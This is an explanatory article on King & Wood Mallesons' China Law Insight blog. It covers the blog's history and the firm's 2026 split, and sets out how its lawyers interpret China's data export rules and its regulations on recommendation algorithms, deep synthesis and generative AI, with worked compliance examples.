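# China Law Insight: King &amp; Wood Mallesons' blog on Chinese AI and data law

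## The blog, its authors and the firm behind it

China Law Insight is a blog about Chinese business law. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, a firm headquartered in Beijing, wrote it for companies doing business in China and Chinese companies doing business abroad. The firm was called King & Wood when the blog started. It became King & Wood Mallesons in March 2012, when it combined with Mallesons Stephen Jaques of Australia, and went back to King & Wood when the two separated on 31 March 2026. A typical post is a client alert, which is a short public analysis of a new rule or judgment. These alerts are free to read, keep clients informed and bring in new ones. Posts are in English, Chinese or both.

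### Beginnings

The blog's exact launch date is uncertain, but 2008 is a safe estimate. The oldest English posts by King & Wood lawyers deal with legal changes of 2007 and 2008, such as a new register for mortgages over movable goods. In one of them, the partner Mark Schaub mentions that the government overhauled a foreign investment catalogue "late last year", meaning late 2007. A Chinese post in the King & Wood archive describes amendments to the Civil Procedure Law that took effect on 1 April 2008 as still to come, so it was probably written before then, though the firm may have written it for something else and uploaded it later.

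Practice Source's *China firm choose Canadian company to build their online profile* reproduces a press release from Stem Legal, a Canadian company that does web marketing for law firms. In the release, whose original link includes the year 2008, Stem Legal introduces King & Wood as a new client with more than 650 lawyers and 15 offices, and confirms that the firm's lawyers were already blogging at China Law Insight.

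King & Wood published an early piece on personal data in about September 2008. In it, Li Yongmei discussed a draft amendment to the Criminal Law that proposed, for the first time, criminal charges for violations involving personal information. Li hoped the amendment would bring some peace to people pestered by phone with offers of private tutoring, apartments and insurance.

At the time of its Australian merger, King & Wood Mallesons told the blog's "friends and readers" that the combined group had 1,800 lawyers and 21 offices, and that the blog would continue to cover Chinese law, with a more international view. The notice appears in the blog's March 2012 archive alongside a long Chinese-language overview of Chinese business law for foreign investors.

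### What it published

The blog carried news about the firm as well as legal analysis. In a King & Wood Mallesons listing from February 2017, six of the ten entries are about the firm's own people, clients or cases. The firm announces the promotion of 20 lawyers in its China offices, under a bilingual headline. It reports that its partner Jack Wang won a Finance Lawyer of the Year award, that it advised ING Bank on an aircraft financing, that it got a US$16.5 million arbitration award against the Kyrgyz Republic overturned in Paris, and that it won a first-instance trademark case for the tractor maker Deere. The sixth entry is titled as a legal analysis of a patent dispute between two Chinese drug companies, but the firm's litigators had just won that case for one of them.

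The remaining four entries are ordinary analysis of a Hong Kong tax proposal for aircraft leasing, liability for payment under construction contracts, China's planned cybersecurity review, and new American privacy rules for broadband providers.

The blog's name is also a little misleading. King & Wood Mallesons grouped eight posts from around 2017 under the tag "data protection", and half of them came from its Melbourne and Sydney offices. Those four are about Australia's new duty to notify data breaches, a security guideline for internet-connected devices, Australian digital health records, and whether data counts as "tangible property" under an insurance policy. The mainland firm's data lawyers wrote three posts, about the situation two months after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, the Petya ransomware attack, and a courier company that had started hiding customers' names and phone numbers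 on its waybills. Peter Bullock of the Hong Kong office wrote the eighth. He thought it unsurprising that Chinese companies' boards gave data protection a lower priority than multinationals did, since China had no designated data protection regulator and had only recently begun to write significant rules.

### The law behind the posts

Bullock's remark is now dated. In *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025), American lawyers at Loeb & Loeb call the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the country's primary data regulator. The CAC writes rules on internet content, data and AI, reviews certain data exports, and runs a hotline for companies with questions about them. It is both a state body and a Communist Party body, since the same office serves the Party's central commission on cyberspace affairs.

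Most of the CAC's work comes from three laws. The Cybersecurity Law governs the operation and protection of networks. *Does your data need a visa to travel abroad* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2017), posted on the blog in April 2017, says that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on 7 November 2016, with effect from 1 June 2017. The Data Security Law covers all kinds of data, especially data that affects national security. It was adopted on 10 June 2021 and took effect on 1 September, according to Han Kun (2021), another Chinese law firm. The Personal Information Protection Law, adopted on 20 August 2021 and in effect since that November, is the closest Chinese counterpart to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

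Only the legislature or its Standing Committee can pass a law in the strict sense, and Chinese laws tend to be short and general. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (the central government) issues, rank just below laws, and departmental rules come next. A ministry or a body such as the CAC makes departmental rules under the authority of a law to set the details that companies have to follow, such as thresholds, forms and deadlines. The CAC's March 2024 rule on cross-border data flows is an example. Its first article lists all three laws as the rule's basis, in the English version that Hao (2024) gives in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*.

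Committees of officials, companies and specialists draft technical standards. Most carry the code GB/T, which marks a national standard as recommended. A recommended standard is not binding by itself, but it often supplies working definitions that a law leaves out. Also in spring 2024, a national standards committee released GB/T 43697-2024, on how to sort data into classes and grades (Global Law Office, 2024).

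China has no general AI law, so much of its AI regulation rests on lower-ranking rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Legal Landscapes*, describe a "small-incision" approach in which regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or use as it causes concern, and rely on the cybersecurity and data laws for the rest. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at Han Kun, traces these rules from those on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to measures on human-like interactive services in 2026. According to a guide from the directory publisher Legal 500, mainland laws and regulations don't define "artificial intelligence", so a definition has to come from recommended standards.

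Readers of the blog's old posts will therefore want to check the legal rank of the document being discussed and whether it was final, since it was often a draft. When Ning and colleagues wrote in April 2017, the CAC had only just released the first drafts of some of its implementing measures for comment.

### The data and AI lawyers

Susan Ning (Ning Xuanfeng) is the first author of all three mainland posts under the data protection tag. King & Wood Mallesons' profile of her, *Ning Xuanfeng (Susan)*, lists degrees from Peking University and McGill, admission as a lawyer in 1988 and arrival at the firm in 1995. She manages the firm's Regulatory & Compliance Group, which appears in the blog's 2017 bylines under its older name, Commercial & Regulatory group. Before moving into data law, she worked in international trade and then built a competition practice. She represented the software company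 Qihoo in its suit against Tencent, the first competition case to reach the Supreme People's Court.

Her usual co-author is Wu Han, who also appears as Han Wu, with the surname last. He joined the firm in 2011, and his first degree, before he turned to law, was in geographic information systems. Younger colleagues such as Li Huihui and Yang Nan share many of the bylines. Two lawyers from outside the group, Wang Rui and Song Yafei of the corporate and securities group, wrote the February 2017 post on cybersecurity review.

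Unlike most commentators, Ning says she had a part in making the law. According to her profile, she took "a very active role" in advising the government on the drafting of the Anti-Monopoly Law and all three data laws, and has since helped draft regulations, implementing measures and guidelines and kept a close working relationship with the regulators. The directory Chambers and Partners carries the same text under the heading "Provided by Susan Ning", so it does not independently confirm her account. Ning does not name a clause she worked on, and "very active" could cover anything from a seat in drafting meetings to written comments on a bill.

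More concretely, the team belongs to standards working groups on information security management and big data, and to the general group that coordinates national AI standards. Its standing in the AI group is lower than the profile implies. In 2020 the firm described the team as a "corresponding member" of that group, but it has since dropped the qualifier.

By May 2025 the team had more than ten lawyers in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and counted "algorithm governance" among its specialities, according to the firm's entry in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). Ning and Wu still lead it after the separation. Legal 500 lists Ning as practice head, dividing her time between Beijing and Sanya, and Wu in Beijing. As an example of their recent work, it says they took the tea chain Chagee through a Chinese cybersecurity review before its share listing in the United States,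 so they earn fees from the kind of procedure they explain.

### The 54 articles

The fullest sample of the team's writing is King & Wood Mallesons' *数字社会网络安全、数据合规及治理*, a book-length collection in Chinese from November 2020 with the English title *Cybersecurity, Data Compliance and Governance in Digital Society*. Announcing it on the blog, the firm said that the team had written over a hundred articles on AI, data compliance and cybersecurity, and had chosen 54 from 2016 to 2020. The collection puts 37 of them under data compliance, 13 under cybersecurity and four under AI.

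The four AI pieces deal with ethics codes, smart cities, ethical risks and face recognition. China had no AI rules of its own yet when the opening article appeared in September 2019, so the article covers ethics documents from the European Union, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Australia, and then provisions of general Chinese law that already apply to AI. One is Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, which requires a shop that personalises its search results to also offer results that ignore the customer's traits. Another is a draft rule on web scraping, the automated copying of websites to gather data, for example to train AI systems. A scraper that took up more than a third of a site's average daily traffic would have had to stop if the site asked.

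Other pieces cover cookies, children's data, genetic resources, connected cars, hospital records during the pandemic and foreign acquisitions. Many titles are lines of classical poetry. At least two pieces, one on Petya and one on the first months of the Cybersecurity Law, also ran in English on China Law Insight.

The firm warns in the front matter that the collection is not its legal opinion and that it kept some outdated statements to show the law at the time. The second warning matters because all 54 articles predate two of the three basic laws. Wang Ling, who signed the preface, wrote that the firm closely follows the Party leadership and the State Council in promoting the digital economy. The firm had just opened a digital-economy legal service centre in Sanya, which it said was a response to a call from Xi Jinping and the central government.

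### After 2021

The blog's data posts thin out in the summer of 2021. King & Wood Mallesons' top post under the Chinese tag for cybersecurity and data compliance is a set of eight questions and answers on the CAC's draft revision of the cybersecurity review rules, released on 10 July 2021. Below it are posts on the Data Security Law and one from a series on algorithm governance, comparing how different countries regulate algorithms. The algorithm post predates the first of China's AI rules, which took effect in March 2022. The date of the blog's latest post on any subject is unclear from the sources.

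The lawyers did not stop writing. In 2020, the team's piece on smart cities already linked to its recent articles on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, rather than on the blog. The China chapter that Ning and Wu (2022) wrote for *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data 2022*, an international guide, is on the firm's main website. King & Wood Mallesons' *香港上诉法庭就维好协议的反转判决* (2024), a brochure on a Hong Kong court ruling, refers readers to a February 2024 article in the "latest thinking" section of the same site. The last blog post on the publication list in Ning's profile dates from March 2018, and the later entries, which run up to 2024, are all chapters in guides from outside publishers. New analysis had most likely moved to the main site and to such guides, but there is no announcement to confirm this.

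The firm then split. The Global Legal Post's *'Different strategic horizons': King & Wood Mallesons to split* (2025) explains that it was a verein, in which separate partnerships share a brand but keep their own profits. In a joint statement, the Chinese and Australian partnerships said that from 31 March 2026 they would operate as King & Wood and Mallesons, and might still work together, though not exclusively. They cited differing strategic priorities. The Global Legal Post grouped the split with other retreats from China, including the 2023 split between Dentons and its Chinese member firm Dacheng, which it attributed to China's tightening rules on cybersecurity, data and national security.

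King & Wood kept the offices in Hong Kong, Japan and the United States. *Merger Control 2026* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists Canada among the places where King & Wood practises. Mallesons kept Australia and probably Singapore, since its website has a Singapore edition and the King & Wood list omits Singapore. The firm's European arm had already collapsed in 2017, and the practice that the Chinese side built in its place passed to Eversheds Sutherland in 2023.

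The two partnerships did not mention China Law Insight in their statement. King & Wood is the most likely to have kept the blog, since it started it four years before the merger and supplied its writing on Chinese law, but there is no record of who runs the domain today. The Melbourne and Sydney offices, which also wrote posts, now belong to a different firm.

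## How the blog explains China's data export rules

China's data export rules apply when a company in mainland China sends personal information or "important data" to a recipient outside the mainland, or lets someone outside open it remotely. Important data is a legal class of data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. The CAC repeated in April 2025 that the rules do not cover other data, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025).

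Two long posts on China Law Insight show how the firm's lawyers explain these rules. Ning, Wu and colleagues (2017) wrote about the first draft, and Ning, Wu and colleagues (2021) about a later one. Both posts define the terms, identify who has to comply, explain what triggers a government review, go through the paperwork and give advice, in roughly that order.

### The April 2017 post

The CAC published the first draft on 11 April 2017, seven weeks before the Cybersecurity Law took effect. Article 37 of that law already required operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and important data in China, and to go through a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Critical information infrastructure means systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could threaten national security.

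Ning and colleagues pointed out that the draft went well beyond the law. It applied to every "network operator", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one, and extended the same duties, with necessary changes, to all other organisations and individuals. The lawyers asked whether a travel agency that sends customers' details abroad to organise their trips would have to assess the recipient's security and the destination country's network environment, and whether it would be able to.

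The draft's definitions gave companies little help. The draft defined export as providing data to people or organisations overseas, without specifying a method, so the lawyers read it as covering hard disks and paper files as well as online transfers. For "important data", it referred companies to national standards and guidelines, almost none of which existed yet.

Every network operator had to assess its own data exports at least once a year. In some cases it also had to report them to a regulator, which then had 60 working days to finish its own assessment. Two of these cases depended on the amount of data, with thresholds of 500,000 people and 1,000 gigabytes. The lawyers said in a footnote that such amounts were common, and that data exchange within a multinational would very probably come under the rules.

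They also found gaps in the draft, which did not specify whether a company would get a written decision or could appeal against a refusal. It left penalties to "relevant laws and regulations", but no other law required ordinary network operators to assess their own exports, so the authorities might have been unable to penalise a company that skipped this step.

They advised companies only to follow the drafting, send in comments by 11 May, and try a preliminary assessment of their own data exports. A company that did more would have been very early, because the CAC published new drafts in 2019 and 2021 before it issued a final rule in 2022, according to Gowling WLG's *China data exporters undergo security assessment* (2022).

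### The post on the 2021 draft

The later post is undated, but the lawyers most likely wrote it in November 2021, and certainly before the final rule of July 2022. They mention that the CAC opened a one-month consultation on 29 October 2021 and that the Personal Information Protection Law "came into force" on 1 November. Readers could easily mistake the post for a guide to the final rule, because after the first paragraph the lawyers mostly call the draft "the Measures".

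The lawyers first explain who has to comply. The draft applied to "data processors", which the Data Security Law mentions but does not define. Under the Cybersecurity Law, only operators of critical infrastructure needed an assessment. The two 2021 laws extended this requirement to other companies that export important data or handle more personal information than the CAC's threshold. These laws gave a legal basis to the wide scope that the lawyers had questioned in 2017.

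Ning and colleagues then interpret "overseas" to include Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, based on general usage in Chinese law, such as the Exit and Entry Administration Law. On that reading, an ordinary transfer of customer files to a company's regional head office in Hong Kong is a data export.

The lawyers also discuss companies that list shares abroad. Under another draft from 2021, a company with personal information on more than a million users would need a cybersecurity review before a foreign listing. Such a company would also have to give some data to foreign advisers and regulators, which could trigger an export security assessment. The lawyers considered the two procedures separate and could not rule out that a company would need both.

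Under the draft, an exporter needed an assessment by the CAC if any of these applied:

- It operated critical information infrastructure.
- It handled the personal information of more than a million people.
- The data included important data.
- It had exported the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive personal information of 10,000.
- The CAC had prescribed some other case.

Sensitive personal information includes biometrics, medical records, financial accounts and whereabouts, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The million-person test depends on how much data a company handles, so a company with two million customers would have needed an assessment to send just one customer's details abroad. The lawyers expected many companies to meet one of the tests and suggested storing data in China to reduce long-term compliance costs.

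The draft's clause on critical infrastructure left out the usual words limiting the duty to data collected in China. The lawyers thought the omission might be shorthand, or might be meant to cover data that operators collect while serving customers abroad. Either way, they recommended that operators apply for an assessment before exporting.

Most of the paperwork concerns the self-assessment and the contract with the recipient. In the self-assessment, the exporter examines why it is sending the data, how much it is sending, how sensitive the data is, and whether the recipient can protect it. The contract has to cover how the recipient will use the data, where and for how long the data will be stored, limits on passing it on, changes in the recipient's ownership or local law, liability and disputes, and emergencies. The lawyers emphasize the limits on passing data on.

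The blog interprets the self-assessment as mandatory for every exporter, including those below the thresholds. It recommends combining this with the impact assessment that the Personal Information Protection Law already requires, to save work. It also covers the fines under that law, which can reach RMB 1 million for a company that refuses to correct a violation, and RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

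### The final rule and the other two routes

The CAC issued the final rule on 7 July 2022, with effect from 1 September. The thresholds were the same as in the draft, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases Measures for a Security Assessment of Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2022), so the post's figures were still correct. But the final rule counted exports from 1 January of the previous year, while the lawyers had described the count only as cumulative. The final rule also narrowed the self-assessment duty by requiring a self-assessment before a company applies to the CAC, not before every export (Article 5, in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures*, 2022).

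An applicant sends its provincial cyberspace office an application letter, the self-assessment report, the planned contract and any other necessary materials. The provincial office has five working days to check that the file is complete. The national CAC then has seven working days to accept it and 45 to decide, so a simple case can take up to 57 working days, and the CAC can extend this for complicated cases. The CAC must give its result in writing, and a company that disagrees has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. These provisions settle two of the questions from 2017, though the rule does not require the CAC to give reasons.

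The assessment is one of three routes in the Personal Information Protection Law. A smaller exporter can use the standard contract, a CAC template that it signs with the foreign recipient. The contract became available on 1 June 2023, with a six-month grace period, according to Mondaq's *China releases standard contract for cross-border transfer of personal information*. The other option is certification by a qualified institution. The first rules on certification date from 2022, but the CAC and the market regulator did not issue full measures until 14 October 2025, according to CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 January 2026.

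### The changes of March 2024

On 22 March 2024 the CAC relaxed its data export rules with a new rule that took effect the same day. Fu, Zhou and Yang (2024) covered it on China Law Insight in one paragraph, with a link to a longer text. They wrote that the new rule had "significantly eased" the triggers, and that some existing requirements were "rather stringent and onerous", especially for multinationals with limited resources in China.

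The table compares the two sets of thresholds for a company that does not operate critical infrastructure and has no exemption.

| | Under the 2022 rule | Since 22 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | 1 January of the previous year | 1 January of the current year |
| Non-sensitive data, under 100,000 people | Standard contract or certification | No procedure |
| Non-sensitive data, 100,000 to 1 million people | Assessment | Standard contract or certification |
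| Non-sensitive data, 1 million people or more | Assessment | Assessment |
| Sensitive data, under 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive data, 10,000 people or more | Assessment | Assessment |
| Company handles data on over 1 million people | Assessment for any export of personal information | No longer a trigger |
| Validity of a successful assessment | Two years | Three years, with extensions |

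The rule also exempts some exports regardless of size. In Hao's translation, these include exports that are really necessary for a contract with the individual (such as a hotel booking or a bank transfer), for managing staff under lawful employment rules, or for protecting someone in an emergency. A company can also send back personal information it received from abroad and processed in China, as long as it adds no domestic personal information or important data. Duan and Wang (2024) advise in *Bytes Without Borders* reading the staff exemption strictly, since it might not cover job applicants.

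A company excludes exempt data before checking its total against the thresholds, as Han Kun explains. It also counts each person only once. Exporters of exempt data can skip the procedure, but they still have to inform people, get their separate consent where the law requires it, and carry out an impact assessment.

Free trade zones can publish "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three procedures. Companies in the zone can export anything not on the list without going through those procedures. According to CAC answers translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, the lists cover 17 fields, including cars, medicines and retail. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its system in May 2026. In February 2026, eight government bodies, including the CAC, issued separate guidance for car companies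 on exports and important data (DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026)).

### An example with 150,000 customers

Suppose a retailer in China wants to send its foreign parent company the names and purchase histories of 150,000 customers. None of the data is sensitive or important, and the retailer exports no other data. It holds data on fewer than a million people and does not operate critical infrastructure, and no exemption applies.

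Under the 2022 rule, the retailer needs a security assessment because 150,000 is above the limit of 100,000. It can't rely on the standard contract alone. Duan, Cai and colleagues explain that the draft contract rules applied only to companies below all the assessment thresholds.

Under today's rules, 150,000 falls in the range between 100,000 and 1 million, so the retailer can choose between the standard contract and certification, and does not need the CAC's assessment.

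If the retailer sends data on 90,000 customers one year and on 60,000 different customers the next, the 2022 rule adds them together and requires an assessment in the second year. Today each year counts separately, so the retailer needs none of the three procedures because both numbers are under 100,000. It also needs none if it sends data on all 150,000 customers in one year but has to send the details of 60,000 of them abroad to deliver their orders, because those 60,000 are exempt and only the other 90,000 count.

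### Which readings still hold

The reading of "overseas" still holds. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2024 rule exempts Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan, and DigiChina's translators add the word "mainland" to the 2022 rule's reference to Chinese territory. The contract terms in the 2021 post are nearly the same as those in the final rule. The limit of 10,000 people for sensitive information and the special treatment of critical infrastructure also remain.

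The post is out of date on the 100,000-person and million-person triggers, the two-year validity and the self-assessment for every exporter. It also suggests storing data in China, but this only helps if nobody outside the mainland can open the data. The CAC counts remote access from abroad as an export, according to the official answers discussed in Jingtian & Gongcheng's *China Officially Released Its Security Assessment Rules For Cross-border Data Transfer* (2022).

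The 2017 post is mainly of historical interest, though some of its objections were sound. The lawyers complained that companies could not tell what counted as important data. Since 2024, a company has to declare data as important only if the authorities have told it that the data is important or have published that classification, as Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) confirms.

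The travel agency also got an answer, because the 2024 exemptions cover flight and hotel bookings and visa applications, but the exemptions have limits. In July 2026 the Shanghai regulator announced that it had fined the travel company Ctrip RMB 10 million (US$1.4 million) for exporting personal information without the required assessment. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest fine so far under the export rules. The regulator gave few details, but China Briefing infers that Ctrip exported more than it needed for customers' bookings. The fine is ten times the maximum for a company that merely refuses to correct a violation, so the regulator must have used the higher scale for serious cases, which the lawyers described in 2021.

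### Exporting models and know-how

Neither of the two long posts discusses AI. The team connects AI to data exports in a July 2026 article, *从资本出境到能力出境* ("From capital export to capability export"), published on WeChat and republished by the business site Huxiu. The article discusses new State Council rules on Chinese investment abroad, in force since 1 July 2026. Ning, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that for companies that depend on data and AI, the sensitive issue is often whether data, algorithms, models, staff experience and technical support move abroad with the deal, rather than where the money goes.

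The lawyers call this "capability export" and acknowledge that it is not a legal term. In their view, a foreign company can gain a capability even if no data physically leaves China and no intellectual property changes hands. They would ask whether the company can now run, copy and improve the system itself. The thresholds for personal information don't measure this, since they depend only on the number of people in a dataset.

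King & Wood Mallesons considers long-term remote access to systems in China the easiest risk to underestimate. The firm advises giving foreign users separate permissions, limiting these to the minimum necessary, and checking regularly whether the users still need them. It also warns that a confidentiality agreement does not replace the export procedures when a Chinese company opens its data to a foreign partner before a deal.

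## How the firm's lawyers read the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

Three regulations govern most AI services for the Chinese public. The Algorithm Provisions, which cover recommendation algorithms in internet services, took effect on 1 March 2022. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which cover synthetic text, images, audio and video, took effect on 10 January 2023, and the Generative AI Measures on 15 August 2023. None replaces an earlier one, so a single chatbot can come under all three.

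China Law Insight covered the Algorithm Provisions at least twice. The data team posted an analysis of the draft in September 2021, and the firm's profile in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025 Comparisons* (2025) lists a 2022 post on the management of recommendation algorithms. King & Wood Mallesons' *网络安全、数据治理与反垄断合集(上篇)* (2023), a collection of the team's work, includes an article by Ning and Wu with the same title in Chinese, which is very likely the same text. The blog does not seem to have covered the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, but the team wrote about them in that collection and in its China chapters for Chambers and Partners' AI guides.

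### Recommendation algorithms

The Algorithm Provisions are broader than their name. They cover five kinds of algorithm:

- those that generate or synthesise content
- those that push personalised content
- those that rank and select items
- those that search and filter
- those that dispatch work or make decisions, such as assigning orders to couriers

The first kind brings in text generators, which recommend nothing in the ordinary sense.

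A company that uses any of these in an internet information service has to review its algorithms regularly, deal with illegal content, and avoid models that lead users into addiction or overspending. It has to tell users about the algorithm and publish its basic principles. Users can switch recommendations off or ask for results that ignore their personal traits, and they can delete the tags the company uses to profile them. The company has further duties towards children, old people and workers who get their jobs through an app.

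*算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* ("Algorithmic recommendations can finally be switched off") describes China's rules on algorithmic recommendation as the world's first law of its kind. But China already had versions of the off switch, in the E-Commerce Law for shop search results and in the Personal Information Protection Law for automated marketing.

Companies must also file their algorithms with the CAC, but only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". A 2018 rule from the CAC and the police applies this phrase to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people. The company must file within ten working days of starting the service. It gives its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish, and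 then displays its filing number. It has ten working days to report changes and twenty to deregister after closing the service.

Ning and Wu give face recognition as an example of an algorithm with these attributes, but they do not explain why, and it is hard to see how recognising a face shapes public opinion. They are more convincing on the self-assessment report. They conclude that these companies have a duty to assess themselves, since the filing form includes a request for the report. They suggest checking robustness, fairness, transparency and whether the algorithm uses more data than it needs.

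The two lawyers compare the final text with the draft and find that regulation is getting stricter. The draft had put the CAC in charge, but four bodies now enforce the rule together, and the final text has more on ethics review. The lawyers also point out that, to apply the new protections for old people, a company whose product is for everyone may first have to find out which users are old, and that it is not obvious how to do that lawfully.

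Their list of changes is incomplete. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, the final text also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", a change in the opposite direction from those they list. It also added an article against using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, which is an odd thing for a competition lawyer like Ning to leave out.

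They also leave out the fines. For most breaches, the authorities first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000 and suspend its information updates, which would hurt a large platform far more than the fine.

Filing began slowly. According to the team's review of 2022, the CAC's list from August of that year had 30 algorithms and its October list had 70. Companies file each algorithm individually, so NetEase's media company had separate filings for pushing news, for search and for its news feed.

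### Deep synthesis

The Deep Synthesis Provisions arose from concern about deepfakes. Ning, Wu and colleagues trace that concern to the face-swapping craze of 2019, when the industry ministry summoned the company behind one popular app over its handling of personal data. In March 2021 the authorities summoned 11 more companies that ran voice-based social apps or used deepfake technology. But the provisions cover any use of generative algorithms to make text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The lawyers' examples include chatbots, audiobooks, virtual singers and film restoration.

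The firm's lawyers raised two objections to the January 2022 draft of the deep synthesis rules. First, the draft defined "provider" to include companies that only supply technology. Such companies never deal with the public, so the lawyers asked whether they really needed to publish platform rules for users. Second, the draft seemed to require every provider to file its algorithms, as if all deep synthesis could shape public opinion.

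The CAC changed both points in the final text, as the team noted in its review of 2022. The final rule separates three roles:

- The *provider* offers the service. It has to verify users' identities, review what they put in and what comes out, label the output, keep logs and handle complaints.
- The *technical supporter* supplies the technology. Its main duties concern training data, security and the algorithm itself.
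- The *user* must not make illegal content, and needs a person's separate consent before editing their face or voice.

Filing is now compulsory only for services that meet the public opinion test. In their chapter for Chambers and Partners' 2025 guide, the firm's lawyers write that providers of such services must carry out a security assessment before launch, but that technical supporters have no such duty. A model supplier should not rely on this, because Article 15 of the final rule also requires an assessment from technical supporters whose tools can generate or edit faces or voices, or content that may affect national security. Article 19 requires technical supporters to file in the same way as providers.

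Providers must add a technical mark to everything their services generate so that they can trace it. They must also add a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public. This applies to chatbots that imitate people, synthetic voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. A conspicuous label is not required for other content, but providers must give users a way to add one. The lawyers contrast China's approach, which puts the labelling duty on the platform, with an American bill that would have put it on whoever makes the deepfake. They wonder whether platforms are technically able to judge if a video is real.

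### Generative AI

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and seven government bodies issued the final Measures in July. The drafters made major concessions in between.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if there is no service to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Provider ensures that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective steps to improve these qualities |
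| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Provider retrains the model within three months | Provider retrains the model or takes other steps, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or termination of the service | Penalties under existing laws; otherwise warnings, correction orders and suspension |

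The firm's lawyers call the final text more flexible and feasible than the draft, citing the training data duty as an example. A company can show that it worked to improve its data, but it could hardly have guaranteed that everything in a dataset scraped from the internet was true. Cai Peng of the firm Zhong Lun also found the duties more restrained than in the draft, and PwC's Chinese newsletter from August 2023 welcomed the removal of the fines.

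Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, emphasize how much the CAC revised the draft after public feedback. In the Chinese version, they say that the exemption for research greatly reduces the burden on developers, and that the exemption for internal use reassures companies that want AI only to make their own staff more efficient. The research exemption is weaker than it looks, because the training data duties cover pre-training. A developer that ignores those duties before launching a public service cannot easily fix the problem afterwards.

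Providers must still use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal information where the law requires it, and prevent discrimination. They are also responsible for generated content as its producer, which goes further than the usual duties of a platform that hosts other people's posts.

The service security assessment, which is separate from the assessment for data exports, was the vaguest part at first. In their review of 2022, the firm's lawyers complained that the Algorithm Provisions did not specify who should carry out the assessment or what it should cover. In February 2024, a standards committee issued the first detailed guidance for generative AI, *Basic Requirements for Security of Generative AI Services*. The firm considers following this document an effective way to carry out assessments. It covers the sources of training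 data and the safety of output, and calls for a mix of languages and of Chinese and foreign sources.

### A chatbot on another company's model

Suppose a bookseller in Shanghai adds a public chatbot to its app. Customers can ask it about anything. The chatbot runs on a model that another Chinese company supplies through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.

Under the Algorithm Provisions, the chatbot counts as a generative algorithm. If it also suggests books based on past purchases, customers must be able to switch that off. The bookseller has to explain how the chatbot works. For complex models, Ning and Wu suggest describing the purpose of the design and the factors that influence the results. The bookseller did not build the model, so it will need this information from the supplier and should ask for it in the contract.

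It should also assume it has to file. People can use an open-ended chatbot to discuss public affairs, so a regulator is unlikely to accept that it has no effect on public opinion. The provider of a chatbot that only answers questions about deliveries would have a better case for not filing.

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the bookseller is the provider and the model company is the technical supporter. The bookseller labels the answers and verifies its users' identities. DLA Piper says a mobile phone number is enough for this verification. The model company manages the training data and makes its own filing.

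The Generative AI Measures instead define a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through an API, so both companies could be providers. But in the 2025 view of the firm's lawyers, a supplier that only provides API access may be liable only after the fact, for example if it fails to delete content when a copyright holder complains. This fits how courts have ruled in copyright disputes. In a 2024 case over images of the superhero Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform's liability depends on the situation and the specific act. The supplier may still have regulatory duties such as filing.

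The lawyers advise a company in the bookseller's position to check that data sources are lawful and to get guarantees from the data suppliers. They also recommend a guarantee that further development of the model will not materially weaken its original security measures. They warn that contracts offer limited protection, since a powerful supplier can use one to push its liability onto a smaller customer.

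Before launch, the bookseller needs to deal with the security assessment and filing under Article 17 of the Measures. If the supplier has already filed its model, the bookseller can use a lighter procedure and register its application with the local cyberspace office. The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require app stores to verify assessments and filings.

The Measures do not apply if only the bookseller's own staff use the chatbot. The data laws still apply, including the export rules if staff enter customers' details into a model that runs abroad.

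Using a foreign model would make a much bigger difference. The *Basic Requirements* require companies that build on someone else's model to choose one on file with the authorities, which in effect excludes the main American models. PwC (2023) notes that the CAC can use technical means to block foreign AI services that break the rules. 解 and 赵 of Han Kun describe how a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT on 31 July 2023, before the Measures took effect, and told the developers that they lacked the licences that deep synthesis services need in China.

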